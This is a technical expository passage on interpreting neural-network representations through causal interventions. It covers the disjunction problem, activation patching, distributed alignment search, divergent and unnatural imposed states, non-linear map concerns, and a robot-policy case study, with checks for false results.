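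Natural errors are harder for this approach. Suppose a neural network follows the model almost perfectly but treats one pair of different faces as the same. We would like to say that the network misrepresents that pair. But another model, with this exception built into its second variable, fits the network exactly, and according to that model the network makes no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with "same expression" as one reading and "same expression, or this particular pair" as the other. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring a simpler model that fits slightly less well. They suggest doing so because the larger system may tend to correct the exception, as in Buckner's theory, and because simpler models may make better predictions.

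In a wrong-object test on the exceptional pair, setting the network's state to "different" corrects an error under the simple model but introduces one under the exact model. For two smiling faces, "different" is wrong under both models. So an imposed state can count as an error even under a model in which the undisturbed network never makes one.

A more serious difficulty is that if causal role alone determined content, a network's states could have almost any content. Researchers match a model's variables to a network by translating the network's internal values into new ones, for example by rotating the space in which they lie. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it if the translation can be as complicated as needed. The proof requires only that the network be large enough and that its layers lose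 almost no information. However, Sutter and colleagues found the required translations very hard to learn in practice, which suggests that these translations have little to do with how the networks work.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such matches count as implementing an algorithm, but they don't think all of them explain much. They look for matches that predict what an agent will do in new cases. If the child represents sameness in general, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, her state represents sameness in a limited range of cases at best. They think a similar approach has worked for language models. Huang and colleagues found that locating such variables helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might be given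 prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

### Whether anything matters besides prediction

Once we know which animals put the person into her "horse" state, what she does in that state and how learning would change it, there may be no further question about its content. On a deflationary view there is none, and labels such as "horse" are useful only for making predictions. If she fetches a saddle in the dark and is surprised to see horns when someone turns on a light, "horse" is the better label. If she expected horns about half the time, "horse or cow at night" would be better, and the horns would not show that she had been wrong.

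Baker and colleagues similarly think that claims about content depend on hypotheses about the system's goals and about what its parts contribute. But whether a brain has the structure that a theory attributes to it is still a factual question.

The deflationary view fits the wrong-object test well because the test measures behaviour. A deflationist can stop at reporting that, under both rules, the agent treats a large block as it normally treats a small one. Calling the imposed state an error adds a comparison with some standard, such as what earned rewards in training or what the agent would later correct. If an agent learned the task and its connections were then frozen, it is in error by the first standard but not by the second, and no further wrong-object test will show which standard is right.

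But even if only predictions matter, some labels are better than others. Labeling the imposed state "small block, or large block during an experiment" does not by itself tell us what the agent will do under the reverse rule, which requires it to avoid small blocks and catch large ones. To predict that the agent will avoid the block, we have to add that it treats both cases as it treats small blocks. The prediction then depends only on the word "small", and the rest of the label only lets us avoid saying that the agent is in error.

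Predictions can also distinguish a change in what an agent represents from other interference. Baker and colleagues contrast a stroke that affects a frog's hunting with stimulation that makes it hallucinate a worm. Both change the frog's behaviour, but only the hallucination does so through its content. A frog that hallucinates a worm on its left should turn left before it strikes, and turn right if the experimenter instead stimulates the neurons for a worm on the right. There is no reason to expect such orderly effects from a stroke.

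## Imposed states: when the test gives a false result

When an agent moves under a large block because an experimenter has given it the "small" state, we infer that this state also guides it the rest of the time. The test can give a false result in two ways. The imposed state may produce the predicted behaviour by a route the agent doesn't normally use, or a state that normally guides the agent may have no visible effect when an experimenter changes it.

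### Activations outside the normal range

In the two-unit agent, C had no outgoing connections, so setting it never did anything. Suppose it now has one. Let M and C be +1 for a small block and −1 for a large one, and add a unit E with the value

E = max(0, C − 1.5)

The agent moves towards the block if M + 4E is above zero, and away from it otherwise. When the agent runs normally, C never exceeds 1, so E is always 0 and M alone determines the movement. C still carries a full bit of information about size, but the agent still doesn't use it.

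An experimenter now drops a large block, which makes M and C both −1, and then raises C:

| Value of C | E | M + 4E | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, as for a large block | 0 | −1 | Away |
| 1, as for a small block | 0 | −1 | Away |
| 3, which no block produces | 1.5 | 5 | Towards |

Setting C to 1 has no effect, which is the correct result. An experimenter who thinks the change was too small might double it, setting C to 3, and the agent would then move under the large block. The transfer score would be 1, although no real block has ever influenced this agent through C. In a large network, random changes of the same size would seldom activate E, so a control using random changes could miss the problem. The reverse swap would reveal it here, because lowering C to −3 leaves E at 0. But another network might have a similar pathway in the opposite direction.

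Strong interventions are common enough for this to matter. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

They also prove that a swap can produce a state outside the normal range even when no value is exaggerated. Suppose the states for small blocks fill a disc of radius 1 around the point (0, 0), where the two coordinates are the values of two units. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. Each value is normal by itself, but no small block produces the pair. With enough swaps, this will happen for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

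### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues then looked for such divergence in three common methods. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of state. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned features, and the rewritten version replaces the original. Distributed alignment search learns which part of the state to swap. They compared imposed states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong, since some divergence is harmless.

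Divergence is harmless to a claim about behaviour if the rest of the network is unaffected by it. For example, if a later layer responds only to a unit's sign, changing that unit from 0.9 to 0.4 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the behaviour will be the same. Divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, like the one through E, that is inactive in natural states.

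Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a small network that adds up the values of three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. Two natural states belong to class A, with totals of 0.25 and 0.5, and two belong to class B, with totals of 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B states raises their totals to 0.5 and 0.25, so the network assigns both to A. But the total of 0.5 comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive in all four natural states. When Grant and colleagues moved that imposed state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the unit became inactive and the network no longer assigned the state to A.

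In this example, the push is misleading only about which later units are responsible for the answer. Copying in either natural A state would have made the network answer A by its normal route, so the layer does drive the answer. Averaging states can also mislead, because the exact average of the two A states has a total of 0, and the network would assign it to B.

Some harmful changes show up only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third possible answer, the same push gives the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it gives the third answer, which the undisturbed network would not have given there. Ruling out such effects completely would require testing every context, which is seldom possible.

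### Searching for the part of the state to replace

An experimenter who swaps single neurons may miss a representation that is spread over several. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are approximately

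- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, so that h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. The experimenter tries to make the network represent the first input as 1 by copying in the value h₁ has when both inputs are 1, which is 0.60. The sum of h₁ and h₂ is now 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". This is a false negative, because the network does represent its first input. The hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back gives x₁ and x₂ exactly. If the experimenter sets x₁ to 1 in these coordinates and then undoes the rotation, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true".

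Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, with a variable such as "the first input" or "the size of the block".
2. The computer rotates the network's state for the present input and its state for a donor input.
3. It replaces some of the rotated values with the donor's, undoes the rotation, and lets the network finish.
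4. It compares the network's answer with the answer the algorithm gives after the same change.
5. It adjusts the rotation to make the two answers agree more often, leaving the network's own connections alone.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% with a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, using a variable for whether the objects in each pair match.

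They also scored 100% with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The variable they tested was whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that this part of the state could be split into representations of the two words, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them. A researcher can therefore get a perfect score and still be wrong about what a state represents.

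### A direction that combines an idle unit with a dormant one

The search favours any rotation that produces the predicted behaviour, however it does so. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023, as Grant and colleagues recount, that it can therefore select a misleading combination of two components. One has no effect on the behaviour, and the other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary with the input but would affect the behaviour if it did.

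The two-unit agent shows how this happens. Let C again be an idle copy of M, and add a unit D that is always 0. The agent moves towards the block if M + 3D is above zero. The pair (C, D) is (1, 0) for a small block and (−1, 0) for a large one.

Suppose the search picks the direction halfway between the two units, v = (1, 1)/√2. Along v, the small block's state measures 1/√2 and the large block's −1/√2. Replacing the large block's value with the small block's therefore means adding √2 × v, which is (1, 1), and

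(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

D is now 1, so M + 3D is −1 + 3 = 2, and the agent moves under the large block. The reverse swap makes D −1 while a small block is falling, so M + 3D is 1 − 3 = −2, and the agent moves away. Copying from another block of the same size changes nothing, as it should. The direction passes these controls because C carries the information about size and D influences the movement, although neither unit does both.

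Grant and colleagues' remedy is to make the search pay for unnatural states. They average natural states that have the properties the imposed state is supposed to have, and call the result h\*. If ĥ is the imposed state, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*)

where the first term measures the distance between the two states and the cosine measures how closely their directions agree. In the agent above, h\* for a small block is (1, 0) and the imposed state is (0, 1). The penalty is 1, compared with −½ for a perfect match. A search that took the penalty seriously would avoid this direction and, among these two units, find nothing that both looks natural and changes the movement. That would be the right answer.

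Adding a small penalty to a search in a 7-billion-parameter language model moved the imposed states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. Another experiment, on a small network with ten artificial classes, used a version of the penalty alone, without rewarding the search for the predicted behaviour. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary search.

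A harder test ran the search on one group of classes and applied the result to another. The penalised search did better, and differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. This is encouraging, but the network was very simple. A smaller divergence may also still be unsafe, because a hidden pathway may become active just outside the normal range.

### Maps that do the work themselves

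The search uses only rotations, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, allows other kinds of map too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network that performs a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

A sufficiently flexible map can act roughly like a lookup table. Suppose an agent has a different internal state for every possible fall of a block. The map can list which states come from small blocks and which come from large ones, even if the agent never groups them that way. When the experimenter changes "large" to "small", the map can return a state already found to make the agent catch the block. The agent will then behave as predicted because of the grouping in the map.

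The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to reach over 80% accuracy on the matching-pairs task in networks with random connections. They also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to" with the right name. The maps reached 100% accuracy even in models with random connections, which could not do this task. Some of the maps that exist according to the theorem are hard to learn, but given these results, that is only limited reassurance.

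Defenders of the method have several replies. One is to require success on new cases, as Geiger and colleagues do in their account of computational explanation. If a map has only sorted the states used to find it, there is no reason to expect it to sort new ones correctly. The new cases should differ in kind, such as striped blocks when the search used only plain ones, because a flexible map may pick up whatever regularities the plain blocks share.

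Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, to which the theorem doesn't apply. But networks don't always store information linearly. Lee and colleagues list language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. A search for a single direction would miss the circle, though a search that could replace a whole plane might find it. Some recurrent networks store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a size. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie on one line, and a linear search can't separate them. Using only linear maps also doesn't protect against the combination of C and D, which needed only one straight direction.

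Sutter and colleagues regard this as a dilemma, since linear maps can miss real representations, unrestricted maps can find representations anywhere, and there is no principled rule for choosing a level of complexity in between. Their results suggest a partial solution, because simpler maps became enough for perfect accuracy on the sentence task as training progressed. A researcher can therefore run the same search on a trained and an untrained network. If the search does equally well on both, the score is no evidence of what the trained network has learned. If a simple map works only on the trained network, training has at least made the information easier to use.

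### States that guide the agent but fail the test

An agent may avoid the large block even though the experimenter has changed a state that normally guides it. This can happen when several copies of the state jointly determine what size the agent treats the block as having. Grant and colleagues note that it is difficult to list all such redundant parts, or all the parts that have an effect only in combination. Fifty units can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a real network has far more than fifty units.

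The result also depends on how finely the experimenter measures behaviour. Suppose the motors add up three copies of the size, each of which is −1 for a large block and +1 for a small one. Changing one copy raises the total from −3 to −1, so the agent still moves away and the transfer score for its choice is 0. But if the experimenter measures the strength of the motor signal, the score is

(−1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 2/6 = 0.33.

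A redundant state that seems to do nothing may still visibly affect the agent's speed or hesitation. If the motors followed a strict majority of the states, it would not affect these either.

Later processing can also undo a change, as when Othello-GPT restored an edited disc's original colour. The edit then doesn't affect the answer, even if the network normally uses the state that was edited.

Timing can produce the same null result, as it did with many of the kicks to Fitzpatrick's agent.

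An agent that can still see the object may correct the imposed state by looking again. Suppose the agent's stored size m moves a fifth of the way towards the latest reading s at each step:

new m = m + 0.2(s − m)

A large block is in view, so s is −1, and the experimenter sets m to +1. Over the next four steps, m falls to 0.60, 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18. The agent moves towards the block if it chooses its direction within three steps, but moves away if it chooses later. In the later case, the test wrongly suggests that m has no influence. The test fails because m is working properly, as a running estimate that new evidence can overrule.

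### A robot with two usable contrasts

Some results are inconclusive because the donor states were unsuitable. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated robots follow instructions or repeat familiar routines. One of the systems, Motus, predicts its own movements and a short video of what will happen next. The researchers asked whether its internal representation of the future steers the robot towards the object it has been told to pick up.

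They used 20 arrangements of a red, a blue and a green block. Each arrangement was tested with the red and blue blocks in their original positions or swapped, and with an instruction asking for red or for blue, which gave 80 conditions. In each condition, they recorded Motus's representation of the near future under the other instruction and copied it into every place where the part that plans movements reads it, leaving the camera images and the instruction unchanged. If this representation encodes which block is the target, a robot told to pick up the red block should now plan to move towards the blue one.

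| Change | Average difference in planned joint positions (radians) | Shift in preference towards the other block (mm) | 95% interval for the shift (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values written back | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.000 |
| Future representation replaced | 0.030 | 0.560 | −0.019 to 1.299 |
| Replacement values scrambled, size of change matched | 0.003 | 0.048 | −0.041 to 0.162 |
| Instruction itself changed | 0.096 | 2.529 | 0.734 to 5.339 |

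The replacement clearly changed the planned movements more than a scrambled change of the same size did. But the shift towards the other block was about half a millimetre, and its interval includes zero. Even changing the instruction moved the preference by only 2.5 millimetres, so the replacement had little normal difference to reproduce.

The main problem is that Motus often failed to follow the instruction. In separate runs, it touched the right block under both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs, and usually touched the same colour whichever colour the instruction named. Its predicted videos showed the robot heading for the requested block in only 31 of the 80 conditions. A donor state recorded under the instruction "blue" was therefore often still a state for picking up the red block. Only two of the contrasts had readable predictions with different targets, and both came from the same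 starting arrangement. In those two, the preference moved 4.4 millimetres away from the donor's target, whereas the hypothesis predicts a move towards it.

Two related cases can't support a conclusion either way. Li and colleagues say they have shown neither that the goal transferred nor that the representation has no influence on it. They call the analysis exploratory, partly because they added the exchanged layouts after looking at early results. They also measured only the planned movements, without letting the robot carry them out, so the experiment could not show whether the robot would have corrected itself after seeing more. A system that follows instructions would be a better subject. LingBot-VA, which they also tested, followed every colour instruction in all ten starting states of a similar scene.

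### Detecting a false result

The Motus problem is the easiest to catch, because the experimenter can check before the test that each donor state comes with the behaviour that fits its object. Other failures need checks of their own:

| Possible problem | Check | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The imposed state is unnatural | Compare it with recorded states for the same object, and list the units that become active only after the change | The effect disappears with a complete recorded state |
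| The direction joins an idle part to a dormant one | Copy the donor's full values for all the units involved | The agent goes back to treating the object correctly |
| The map does the work | Run the same search on an untrained network, and try new kinds of object | The untrained network scores as well, or the new objects fail |
| There are redundant copies | Change several candidates together, and measure the strength of the response | Joint changes work where single ones fail |
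| Later layers repair the state | Read the later layers after the change | The reading shows the imposed object, then returns to the real one |
| The moment is wrong | Repeat the change at many moments | The effect appears only in a limited period |
| The senses correct the state | Hold the imposed value in place, or cover the object | The effect lasts only while the correction is blocked |

In the example with C and D, copying both values from a small block gives (1, 0). D stays at 0, and the agent avoids the large block. In the example with E, setting C to any recorded value does not change the agent's behaviour.

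Most checks for a missed effect change more units, or change them for longer, which makes an unnatural state more likely. Holding a state fixed while the rest of the network reacts to the real block may create combinations that the agent could never reach. After a null result, the experimenter is also tempted to make a larger change, which is how C came to control the agent's movement. It is safer to keep the change the same size as the natural difference between the agent's states for the two objects, and to vary only where and when to make it. After any success, the experimenter needs to repeat the checks for unnatural states and run fresh trials.
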